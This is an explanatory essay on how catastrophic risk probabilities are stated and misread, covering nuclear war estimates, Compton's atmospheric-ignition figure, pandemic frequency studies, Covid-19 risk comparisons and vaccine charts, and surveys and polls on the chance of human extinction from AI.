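A reader who saw only the stated figures could easily rank them wrongly. Hellman's 1% is a yearly risk, while the experts' 5% and the forecasters' 1% cover 21 years. The experts' figure therefore implies about a quarter of Hellman's yearly risk, and the forecasters' about a twentieth. Over the same 21 years, Hellman's rate would give a 19% chance of war. Some differences remain after conversion because the estimates cover different outcomes. A single bomb in one city would count as an attack in Lugar's survey, but it would probably not kill 10 million people.

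The yearly rates also spread the danger evenly over time, whereas Kennedy's odds applied to thirteen days. If most of the risk comes from a few crises, a government in the middle of one would need a new estimate.

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is only weak evidence about which estimate is right. The chance of 81 years without a nuclear war is about 44% at a risk of 1% a year and about 96% at 0.05% a year. The record therefore favors the lower rate by only about two to one, which should not persuade anyone who had strong reasons for believing the higher one.

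*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), which the US National Academies produced at Congress's request, gives no overall probability of nuclear war. The record of crises and near misses helps show what can go wrong, but it is too sparse to show how often, so any estimate of that probability depends heavily on expert judgment and on assumptions about how leaders behave. Such estimates can still help analysts set out the paths to war and see where they disagree. Like the reactor study, they are more useful for identifying which dangers need attention than for measuring the total risk.

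### A clock without a probability

The Doomsday Clock, the best-known public warning about nuclear war, represents catastrophe as midnight but gives no probability. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by veterans of the Manhattan Project, has published it since 1947. The *Bulletin* set the clock to 17 minutes to midnight in 1991, after the Cold War, and to 89 seconds in January 2025.

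The Doomsday Clock has no reference class or period behind it, although it looks like a measurement, so its setting of 89 seconds cannot be converted into a yearly risk. The change from 17 minutes to 89 seconds does not mean that catastrophe became eleven times more likely. The outcome has also changed, because the *Bulletin* now considers climate change, biological threats and AI as well as nuclear weapons. The clock does not follow events closely either. It stood at seven minutes throughout the Cuban missile crisis and next moved in 1963, back to twelve minutes, after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear tests.

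The *Bulletin* presents the Doomsday Clock as a metaphor rather than a forecast, and a metaphor doesn't need a probability. Moving the clock forward warns people that a group of experts is more worried than before, but it doesn't measure the size of the danger, so the clock isn't directly comparable to an estimate such as Hellman's.

### Three in a million

In the summer of 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley, California, Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make the nitrogen in the air fuse. If each reaction released enough heat to start the next, fusion might spread through the whole atmosphere and end life on Earth. Hans Bethe calculated that this could not happen, and on July 16, 1945, scientists exploded the first bomb in the Trinity test in New Mexico.

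The famous figure of about three in a million appeared in a 1959 magazine article, in which the novelist Pearl Buck described an interview with Arthur Compton. By Buck's account, Compton, who had led part of the bomb project, had decided to stop the work if the chance of destroying the Earth was higher than that. The calculated chance was slightly lower, so the work went on.

Bethe rejected this story in 1976. He denied that anyone had ever arrived at a probability of three in a million, and said that igniting the atmosphere was simply impossible. The surviving technical evidence supports his first claim. A 1946 report by Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin found that burning nitrogen would lose more energy as radiation than it released, even under assumptions that favored ignition. That result is a safety margin and doesn't yield a probability. Compton may have had a limit of three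 in a million in mind, but no known calculation from the time produces the figure as an estimate.

Bethe's second point depends on what "probability" means. If the laws of physics rule out ignition, its frequency is zero however many bombs explode. But before the test, physicists also had to consider the chance that their calculation contained a mistake. The 1946 report called for further work because the argument was complex and the experimental evidence incomplete. Bomb designers made a serious error of this kind in the 1954 Castle Bravo test, when they treated one form of lithium as almost inert and the bomb exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force.

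The chance of such a mistake in the calculation would be a one-time risk, whatever its size. Countries with nuclear weapons later exploded about 500 of them in the atmosphere. Someone who treated three in a million as an independent risk for each test would put the total at about 0.15%. But every test relied on the same physics, so the risks were not independent. If the calculation was right about bombs of that kind, the five-hundredth test was as safe as the first, but a bad enough error might have made the first test catastrophic.

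Compton's number has nevertheless become a standard example of how scientists should treat a risk to everyone, and some people now advocate a "Compton constant" for AI. The number can be read as the limit of the risk Compton was prepared to accept on everyone else's behalf, but reading it as an estimate of the actual risk would require a calculation that nobody has found.

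## Pandemics: yearly chances and the danger of one outbreak

Estimates of pandemic risk, like those of nuclear risk, can refer to a year or to a single event. In 2020, people wanted to know both how likely a severe pandemic is in any given year and how dangerous the current one was to someone who caught it. A government deciding how much to spend on preparation needs the first estimate, while a person deciding whether to visit a grandparent needs the second. Neither estimate can be inferred from the other, since a very rare pandemic can be mild for most people who catch it.

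### Four centuries of epidemics

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, estimated the yearly chance of an extreme epidemic from records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and effective drugs ended many of them, and they wanted to study diseases that medicine had done little to stop. They defined an epidemic's intensity as its deaths per year as a share of the world's population. Only 182 epidemics had records of both the death toll and the duration, and the researchers treated the rest as small.

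The distribution of epidemic intensities followed one pattern across the whole period, but the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold. Marani and colleagues therefore used two reference classes, the historical record for the likely size of an epidemic and the years 2000 to 2019 for the current frequency of epidemics.

| Epidemic at least as intense as | Return period | Chance in one year | Chance in 100 years |
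|---|---|---|---|
| The 1918 flu, at the rate around 1918 | 91 years | 1.1% | 67% |
| The 1918 flu, at today's rate | 400 years | 0.25% | 22% |
| The 1918 flu, if new epidemics become three times as frequent | 127 years | 0.8% | 55% |
| Covid-19 as it happened | 59 years | 1.7% | 82% |
| Covid-19 without lockdowns and other controls | 209 years | 0.5% | 38% |

By these estimates, a repeat of the 1918 flu is less than a quarter as likely in any year now as it was then. A method that assumed a constant rate would have given a return period of 235 years throughout. The tripling is a scenario for the coming decades, based on evidence that new diseases emerged increasingly often between 1940 and 2000 as people changed the environment. Even if the risk tripled, it would still be slightly below its 1918 level.

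### Which pandemic is "like Covid-19"

The last two rows of the table both describe a pandemic like Covid-19, but their frequencies differ by a factor of more than three. Covid-19 was killing about 2.5 million people a year when Marani and colleagues wrote, and epidemics at least that intense occur about once every 59 years. But lockdowns, contact tracing and quarantine had held the number down. In one model, some countries would have had up to eight times as many deaths without these measures. If that factor is applied to the whole world, epidemics at least as intense as the result occur about once every 209 years.

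The paper's opening summary gives a 38% lifetime chance of "pandemics similar to COVID-19" but doesn't mention that this figure is for the version without controls and assumes a life of 100 years. News reports then combined it with the yearly figure for the other version. In *Statistics say large pandemics are more likely than we thought*, Penn, writing for Duke University, put the chance at about 2% in any year and concluded that someone born in 2000 had about a 38% chance of experiencing such a pandemic by now. Gavi's *New study suggests risk of extreme pandemics like COVID-19 could increase threefold* and the news site ScienceAlert gave the same two figures but applied the 38% to a whole lifetime.

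At 2% a year, the chance over 21 years is about 35%, so Penn's sentence looks plausible, although it doesn't report the paper's result. The lifetime version is inconsistent with a 2% yearly risk, which gives a chance of about 80% over 80 years, more than twice the figure readers saw.

### "Once in a century"

Penn wrote that Covid-19 may be the deadliest viral outbreak in more than a century. This is a statement about the past that is easily mistaken for a claim that such pandemics come once a century. One long gap is poor evidence for that rate. If pandemics as intense as Covid-19 came every 59 years on average, about 18% of centuries would still have none.

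Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a working paper for the Center for Global Development, explicitly reject the phrase "once in a century". They simulated many possible epidemics on computers and put the chance of one with Covid-19's death toll at 2% to 3% a year, or once in 33 to 50 years. Over a 20-year planning period, that is a 33% to 46% chance of at least one, compared with the 18% implied by "once in a century". A treasury that correctly read the phrase as a 1% yearly chance and set aside money in proportion to the expected loss would save only a third to a half of what it needed. Officials who read it as a waiting time, as many people in the flood experiments did, might put off preparing altogether.

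In a commentary for the Center for Global Development, the researchers argue that the prevailing assumption about epidemic risk makes preparation seem less urgent. They want governments to base budgets on the frequency and severity of epidemics, as they already do for hurricanes and earthquakes. But neither source measures how much any government cut its budget because officials expected to wait a hundred years for the next pandemic.

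Madhav and colleagues also estimate that respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year. As with asteroids, the average does not describe a typical year. Over a century, it adds up to 250 million deaths, but three pandemics that each killed 20 million people would account for only 60 million. Most of the average must therefore come from rarer and far worse pandemics, for which there is the least evidence.

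Some researchers think the estimates are too high. *When models and reality clash* (2024), a review by the University of Leeds project REPPARE, argues that better technology now detects outbreaks that would once have been missed, and that better health care prevents many deaths. An apparent rise in outbreaks may therefore partly reflect better detection. This problem also affects Marani and colleagues' tripling scenario, which relies on a recorded increase in new diseases. It applies less to their 400-year figure, which uses recent counts and assumes no further rise.

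### A year's risk in a few weeks

The statistician David Spiegelhalter, who chaired the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication at the University of Cambridge, tried to explain the danger of the outbreak itself. In March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that about 0.9% of infected people in Britain would die, and gave separate estimates for each age group. In *How much ‘normal’ risk does Covid represent?*, a blog post that month, Spiegelhalter compared these with the ordinary chance that a person of each age dies before their next birthday. He found that for adults over 20, catching the virus carried about as much risk of death as a normal year.

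The match by age made the comparison informative, because an average of 0.9% describes very few people. The ordinary risk of death roughly doubles with every seven years of age, and the risk from Covid-19 rose in a similar way. The same comparison was therefore true for both a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old, although the sizes of their risks were very different. It also gave a clue about who was in danger, because the disease, as Spiegelhalter described it, seemed to multiply a person's existing frailty.

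A simple check supported the match for the country as a whole. The Imperial model predicted 510,000 deaths if 80% of people caught the virus, which implies about 640,000 if everyone did. That is close to the roughly 616,000 people who died in the United Kingdom in 2018.

A risk of death that is modest for one person could be disastrous for a country. In the Science Media Centre's *expert comment on individual and population risk of COVID-19*, Spiegelhalter compared a year's deaths occurring within a few weeks to a month's rain falling in a day, which can cause huge floods. Someone told only that the risk was like a normal year's could understand their own danger but not see why hospitals might collapse.

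The comparison also assumes that people know their normal risk. The oncologist Sundar (2020), in *“Normal” risk and dangers of covid-19*, objected that awareness of it "is not normal", and a reply on The BMJ's website added that people don't think about their risk of death in daily life. To people who don't know their normal risk, "a year's worth" conveys a proportion but not an amount. The Winton Centre's own research that summer, reported in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, found that seeing the Covid-19 risks of other kinds of people helped people more than seeing the chances of other dangers. Spiegelhalter wrote that any public tool using normal risk would need careful evaluation.

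### Extra risk that readers took for no risk

Some readers thought Spiegelhalter meant that Covid-19 added nothing to the risk they already faced. On May 2 he added a note to the post explaining that infection "roughly doubles your risk of dying this year". He worked through the arithmetic in *Use of “normal” risk to improve understanding of dangers of covid-19*, which the BMJ published in September 2020. If p is the chance of dying from other causes this year and Covid-19 adds an independent risk of the same size, the total is

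1 − (1 − p) × (1 − p) = 2p − p²

For someone with a normal risk of death of 1%, infection raises the total to 1.99%. For a very frail person with a normal risk of 60%, it raises the total to 84% rather than 120%, because many people this frail who die from the infection would have died anyway.

The phrase "about the same as a normal year's risk" describes the added risk but can easily be mistaken for the total. The original post added to the confusion. According to a copy on the website Perishable Pundit, it said that the two risks "cannot be simply added", since many people who died of Covid-19 would have died soon anyway, and that infection did not simply double the risk. Six weeks later, Spiegelhalter told readers that infection roughly doubled the risk.

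How much a Covid-19 infection adds to the yearly risk of death depends on how many of those it kills would have died within the year anyway. If half would have, infection would raise the yearly risk by only about half. Deaths in England and Wales between March 7 and June 26 were 58,759 above the five-year average, an increase of 37%. Covid-19 clearly caused many deaths that would not otherwise have happened in those weeks, though some of the victims might have died later that year.

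This episode is good evidence that the public can misunderstand an accurate comparison, but nobody counted how many readers did, or tested whether similar readers would better understand "catching Covid-19 roughly doubles your chance of dying this year." That wording gives the total risk, which should help, but it might have alarmed people whose normal risk was tiny. Schneider and colleagues note that most communication during the pandemic was never tested empirically.

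### Catching the disease and dying of it

"The risk of dying from Covid-19" could mean the chance that an infected person dies, or the chance that a member of the population catches the disease and dies of it. The BMJ article gave both. For the second, Spiegelhalter counted deaths over the 16 weeks of the first wave in England and Wales and converted them into extra days of normal risk.

| Age | Deaths with Covid-19 per 100,000 people in 16 weeks | Equivalent extra days of normal risk |
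|---|---|---|
| 5–14 | 0.04 | 2 |
| 25–34 | 1.6 | 11 |
| 45–54 | 16 | 22 |
| 65–74 | 124 | 31 |
| 90 and over | 2,040 | 36 |

Among people aged 65 to 74, for example, deaths with Covid-19 came to 28% of the normal number for those weeks, and 28% of 112 days is about 31 days. The extra days are easier to compare than the death rates in the table, because they differ by a factor of only 18, while the death rates differ by a factor of nearly 50,000. But the extra days don't show how much more likely an old person was to die than a young one.

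For people over 55, the first wave added about five weeks' worth of normal risk of death, while being infected added slightly more than a year's worth, according to estimates from July 2020. The National's *Risk of death from Covid-19 during height of UK outbreak* confused these two risks. Its opening sentence described the chance of *catching and dying* from the disease as slightly higher than the normal yearly risk of death, but that was true only of the risk of death for people already infected. The headline called the risk during the outbreak "only slightly higher than normal", although it was about a third higher.

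The BBC made a similar mistake in May 2020, as Spiegelhalter recounts in the Winton Centre's *COVID*. Official statisticians had found that people from ethnic minorities were about twice as likely to die of Covid-19, counting everyone in each group, infected or not. A BBC news broadcast reported that they were 90% more likely to die if they became seriously ill. The difference in death rates could have come entirely from a higher chance of infection, in which case better hospital treatment would not have removed it.

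"The risk from AI" can be ambiguous in the same way. It can mean the chance that a transition to far more capable AI ends badly if it happens, or the chance that the transition happens and ends badly.

Even an accurate figure for an age group may mislead someone in that group. Spiegelhalter warned that his numbers were average risks, not the risks of the average person, because people who were already chronically ill accounted for much of the risk. Most healthy people faced a much lower risk than the average for their age.

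### Clots and intensive care on one chart

In spring 2021, regulators linked AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine to a rare and dangerous kind of blood clot. British newspapers often compared this risk to the unrelated risk of a lightning strike. Schneider and colleagues found the phrase "struck by lightning" in 136 articles that mentioned Covid-19 vaccines.

The Winton Centre chose a comparison relevant to the decision. Alexandra Freeman, its director, explains in The BMJ's *Putting risks into context* (2021) that the ideal is to show the same risk with and without a treatment. This kind of clot almost never occurs without a trigger, so the team instead looked for a harm that would feel about as serious, and chose admission to intensive care with Covid-19. The centre's *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021) put the admissions that vaccination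 would prevent on one side of a chart and the clots it would cause on the other, for the same 100,000 people. The team made the charts for policymakers, and Jonathan Van-Tam, England's deputy chief medical officer, used them to explain the vaccination policy at a televised briefing on April 7.

The Winton Centre's figures, per 100,000 people vaccinated, were:

| Age | Admissions prevented in 16 weeks, low exposure | Medium exposure | High exposure | Clots caused |
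|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 6.9 | 1.1 |
| 30–39 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 24.9 | 0.8 |
| 40–49 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 51.5 | 0.5 |
| 50–59 | 10.5 | 31.0 | 95.6 | 0.4 |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 41.3 | 127.7 | 0.2 |

Clots outnumbered prevented admissions only among people in their twenties at low exposure, and that result depended on the chart's 16-week period. The risk of a clot comes once, with the injection, while protection continues as long as the vaccine works. At the same exposure, prevented admissions would match the clots after 22 weeks. The Winton Centre's accompanying text did explain that the benefits would keep growing.

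Two published articles suggest that professional writers understood the charts fairly well. Full Fact's *What’s going on with the AstraZeneca vaccine?* correctly reported the figures for people in their twenties, including that they were per 100,000 people over 16 weeks. A journalist at UnHerd (2021) also understood that the two risks were nearly equal for this group, but took low exposure to mean that two people in 10,000 had the virus. It meant two new infections per 10,000 people every day, or about 220 over 16 weeks, but the chart's footnote had left out "per day".

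The Winton Centre revised the charts within a month. In *Latest data from the MHRA on blood clots* (2021), it added a mention of other benefits and harms to the graphic itself and replaced the circles with another symbol to avoid confusion between the two sets of data.

### Tests of the charts

Freeman reports that many people found the charts helpful. Felgendreff, Siegers and colleagues (2024) tested the idea more fairly in Germany, where trust in the AstraZeneca vaccine was low. In the two experiments in *Infographics on risks associated with COVID-19*, they showed adapted versions of the charts to some participants and no chart to others. In the first experiment, with 824 people, those who saw a chart rated the vaccine's risk at 3.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 for those who saw none, but they were no more willing to take it. The high-exposure chart showed about nine times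 as many prevented admissions as the low-exposure one, but which of the two people saw made no clear difference to either answer.

In the second experiment, 986 people separately rated how likely they thought they were to get a clot from the vaccine. The average rating was 3.8 with a chart and 3.9 without, close to the middle of a scale from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely". The actual chance shown on the chart was about one in 100,000 or less. The chart again lowered the vaccine's perceived risk, so it seems to have changed how people weighed the clots against the benefits, but not how likely they thought a clot was.

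One possible reason is that the charts drew a symbol for each person harmed or helped but not for the other people in the 100,000. *Icon arrays reduce concern over COVID-19 vaccine side effects* (Fansher, Adkins and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of showing everyone. Two days after American health officials paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine over six clots in about 6.8 million doses, the researchers had some participants scroll through a million dots, one of them red. On a scale from 0 to 1, aversion to the vaccine rose by 0.53 after the news among these participants, compared with 0.66 among those who saw no dots. A second experiment gave a similar result. The dots reduced alarm, but the researchers did not ask participants how likely they thought a clot was. They suggest that the red dot may not have mattered, and that scrolling may just have shown people how large a million is.

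Some participants in the second experiment also saw green dots for lives the vaccine would save, but the dots did not further change their view of the vaccine. The picture contained 10,000 green dots. It should have contained 1,000 under the researchers' stated assumptions that one in ten unvaccinated people would catch Covid-19 and one in a hundred of those would die.

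## Surveys that ask for the probability of an AI catastrophe

Asteroid and pandemic estimates start from recorded impacts and outbreaks, but many published figures for AI catastrophe start from a survey. The answers depend on how the survey asks people to state a probability. In one case, changing the way it asked lowered the public's estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by a factor of 600,000.

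### The tournament and its public survey

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to change each other's minds. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on short-term political questions. The Institute also put some of the questions to 912 college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States, according to Williams. In the tournament, extinction meant that no more than about 5,000 people were left.

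Everyone answered in percentages. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the median (the middle answer) was 1% among superforecasters, 5% among the graduates and 6% among experts. The medians for extinction caused by AI were:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| College graduates | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

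The date in the question matters at least as much as the group surveyed. The AI experts' estimate for 2100 is 150 times their estimate for 2030. Someone who heard only "3% by 2100" and spread it evenly over the years would get about 0.3% by 2030, roughly 15 times the experts' own estimate.

The medians also hide enormous disagreement. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. The superforecasters' median began at 0.5% and the AI experts' at 6%, a twelvefold gap that four months of argument reduced only to eightfold. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither group materially changed the other's views.

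In a later project, the Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed even more. The worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the skeptics put it at 0.1%. For the next 1,000 years, the groups gave 40% and 30%. That question also covered less severe disasters, such as the loss of half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing, so the longer period may not fully explain why the estimates were closer. But someone who heard only the 0.1% would have thought the skeptics considered AI almost harmless.

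Both groups in the tournament were volunteers. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup. Many people in that movement see AI as a threat to human survival. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong and the questions would be no fun. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, described their refusals in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

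### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

The graduates' answers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger first thought that the Institute could have "just asked random people on the internet". The Institute then asked the same graduates the question in a different form.

This time, respondents first saw a list of ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then estimated the chance of extinction by filling in the X in "1 in X".

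| Extinction by 2100 | Percentage, no examples | "1 in X", ten examples | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The first answer, 2%, makes AI extinction 6,000 times as likely as a given person's death by lightning, while the second, 1 in 30 million, makes it a hundred times less likely than that. In a world of eight billion people, the two answers correspond to 160 million and about 270 expected deaths, so an official weighing costs and benefits could justify almost any policy by choosing between them.

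Few of the graduates can have meant the lower figures literally. A 1 in 15 million chance of extinction by 2100 is about 1 in 1.2 billion a year. If that rate stayed constant, humanity could expect to last more than a billion years, hundreds of times as long as the genus *Homo* has existed.

It is tempting to credit the whole drop to the "1 in X" format, but the Institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time. For AI extinction, it filled only two of four possible cells:

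| | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 2% | No result |
| "1 in X" | No result | 1 in 30 million |

The graduates were also answering for the second time, and some may have thought harder or guessed that the researchers wanted a new number.

### Better informed or newly anchored

One explanation is that the percentages were too high. Many people have little feel for probabilities below 1%, so they may type "1%" or "2%" to mean "very unlikely". The examples would then have given them a sense of scale, and their second answers would be closer to what they had believed all along. A 2018 survey of 395 Americans fits this account. When asked for the percentage chance of human extinction within 50 years, 34% typed 0, 19% typed 1, and only 5% typed anything in between.

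Karger demonstrated the idea on the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, by asking for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the chance of dying from lightning is about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez raised the guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. Reference events therefore don't always lower estimates, but this was one person answering one question, and Karger left it unclear whether the figures covered a year or a lifetime.

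The rival explanation is anchoring, in which a recently seen number pulls an estimate toward it. People who have just read a list that runs down to 1 in 10 million may assume that a sensible answer is near the bottom. The Institute found some evidence for this when it removed the rarest examples and asked again, and several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger thought they might be badly calibrated, or might only be trying to say that the risk was very low. In either case, their answers depended on which examples the researchers chose.

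The format could act as an anchor even without any list. People usually see percentages in contexts such as elections, where most values lie between 5% and 95%, and "1 in X" in contexts such as lotteries. A risk also seems larger when written as "1 in X", so someone who wants to convey that it is tiny may choose a very large X. But the graduates could write very small percentages when they wanted to, as their median of 0.001% for AI extinction by 2030 shows.

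To separate these effects, researchers could randomly assign new participants to all four cells of the table. A drop among people who saw "1 in X" without examples would suggest that the format lowers answers, while a drop among people who saw examples but answered in percentages would suggest that the examples do. Two more groups could see different lists, one of rare events and one of common events such as rolling a five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If the group that saw rare events gave lower probabilities than the group that saw common ones, that would be strong evidence of anchoring.

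This design would identify the cause of the drop but not which answer to trust. To learn that, researchers would also need to ask participants questions with known answers, such as the one about bee stings, and see which format brought people closest to the truth. Karger admits that findings from risks with a historical record may not apply to a risk that has none.

The groups would have to be large, because these medians are unstable even when the question stays the same. In 2017 Spencer Greenberg asked two online samples of more than 200 Americans each the same question about extinction within 50 years. The medians were 1% and 0.00001%.

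### Whether experts would change their answers too

The superforecasters gave 0.38% and the AI experts 3% in answer to the original question. As of September 2024, the Institute had not given either group the version with examples and "1 in X", although Karger said it might.

In the discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one of the Institute's employees, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. That seems right, but the public's answers dropped so much that even a far smaller effect would matter. If the experts' answers fell by a factor one thousandth as large as the public's, they would still fall 600-fold, from 3% to 1 in 20,000.

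The Institute did plan to study the general problem. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explains that people tend to ignore very unlikely events until someone asks about them, and then give them too much weight. One proposed remedy was to ask only whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. By the time of Karger's interview, the Institute's collaborator Pavel Atanasov had collected forecasts from a few hundred people, and some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others. Karger didn't know whether that would hold in a bigger sample.

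The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says that the tournament's questions ending in 2030 will show whether the people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term extinction risk. That could help decide whom to believe, but everyone's long-term figure would still come from a single format.

### How "half of respondents" became "half of AI researchers"

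The best-known figures from researchers come from AI Impacts, an organization whose lead researcher is Katja Grace. It surveyed people who had published at major AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2022 it contacted 4,271 researchers and received 738 responses, a rate of 17%. The median depended on the wording:

| Outcome in the 2022 survey | Median |
|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence has an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction, assuming that someone builds it | 5% |
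| AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the third outcome can't be more likely than the second. Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves, and the difference may be partly due to chance. A specific account of how things go wrong may also have made the outcome seem more likely.

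People who cited the survey usually chose the 10% figure, which became the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction. That claim was then used to compare AI to an airplane that half its engineers think has a 10% chance of crashing. The claim replaces "respondents" with "researchers" and leaves out disempowerment, which people could survive. It also omits the condition that humans lose control of AI, although the broader question without that condition had a median answer of 5%.

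The serious problem with the survey is that 83% of the people contacted never replied, and nobody knows whether they would have given similar answers. Some critics noted that only 149 people, about 3.5% of those contacted, answered the broader question. That number is low partly because AI Impacts gave each extinction question to a random part of the sample, which makes the median less precise but doesn't bias it.

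The 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered the broader question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. A journalist could therefore accurately report the researchers' estimate as either 5% (the median) or 16% (the mean).

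The broader question sets no time limit. Another group was asked about the risk "within the next 100 years", and its median was also 5%. Perhaps the researchers expected nearly all the danger to come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the period, like the people who insured against a 26% flood risk about equally whether it covered 10 years or 200. In the 2018 survey of Americans, each person gave estimates for 50, 100 and 500 years, and the medians were 1%, 5% and 20%. A 5% risk per century compounds to 23% over 500 years, close to the 20% median, so these people seem to have taken the periods into account when they had several to compare.

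### The criticism and Grace's reply

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. Some questions told respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, an assumption not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the extinction questions didn't specify how extinction would happen, what the AI could do, or a time frame.

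Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face objected that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences. She had ignored her invitation to take the survey, and suspected that it attracted junior researchers and people eager to be heard. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from effective altruist organizations.

Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. To answer earlier complaints about low numbers, the team had invited more people and covered more conferences. As for bias, Grace had written an article setting out arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction.

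Inviting more people does not fix the main weakness, which is that most of those invited don't respond. The number of respondents almost quadrupled between 2022 and 2023, but about 20,000 researchers were invited, and the response rate fell from 17% to about 14%. Nonresponse can bias the result in either direction. Dietterich refused to take part because of the way the survey treated extinction, but very worried researchers might also have declined because they thought they had better things to do. The objection about assuming that the machine gets built is easier to answer, because a conditional estimate is legitimate as long as whoever quotes it includes the condition.

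### An audience at Harvard

A much higher figure came from a public event at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then led a discussion and raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, they asked the audience AI Impacts' broader question, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention".

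Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both times. Their median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look bigger than it was, because attendees chose one of seven ranges and these figures are the midpoints of 40–60% and 60–80%. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 chose the same range both times. Most of the movement came from people who knew less about the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them.

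The 70% estimate assumes that AI development is unregulated. An attendee who expected governments to intervene, and thought that this would help, would have a lower overall estimate. Quoting the 70% without the condition presents a conditional estimate as an overall prediction.

The answer options may also have affected the results. Five of the seven ranges were above 20%, and the lowest was "under 5%", labeled "very unlikely or impossible". Someone who put the probability at 4% would have had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 1 in 30 million.

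Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who attend a talk with such a title are not typical, and that they may have felt pressure to give higher answers afterward. Average confidence also rose, from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, which they interpret as a sense of greater clarity, though no question tested what people had understood. The survey is fair evidence that an hour of discussion can change an interested audience's answers, but a poor guide to how likely the public or AI researchers think extinction is.

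### Polls that offer words instead of numbers

Pollsters usually ask the public to describe the likelihood in words, and often give no time limit. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 44% of respondents thought that AI was somewhat or very likely to cause the end of the human race, with no time limit. Only 34% thought that humanity was likely to go extinct within 100 years from any cause. In the same year, the research organization Rethink Priorities asked about the likelihood of AI causing human extinction within specific periods, and 66% chose "not at all likely" for the next 10 years and 46% for the next 50. These answers are consistent with each other, but a newspaper could use them to report either widespread fear or calm.

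SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults. Of those polled, 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. That may mean opinion had shifted since 2023, though "destroy humanity" is vaguer than "the end of the human race", and some respondents may have been thinking of a ruined society rather than extinction.

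Public First polled Americans for Politico on September 13–15, 2026, the week after Coxon's resignation. According to Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Russian state news report in Chinese, 17% of respondents thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 46% saw a substantial or moderate risk, 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none. The rest didn't know.

News outlets described these answers very differently. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) stayed close to the question. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) added the top two groups, 17% and 46%, and described a perceived risk as a fear. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) went further, although someone can think a risk is moderate without being terrified of it. We also can't tell what percentage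 respondents meant by "moderate." Someone who would have typed 2% might have called that risk small, or called it moderate because the outcome would be so terrible.

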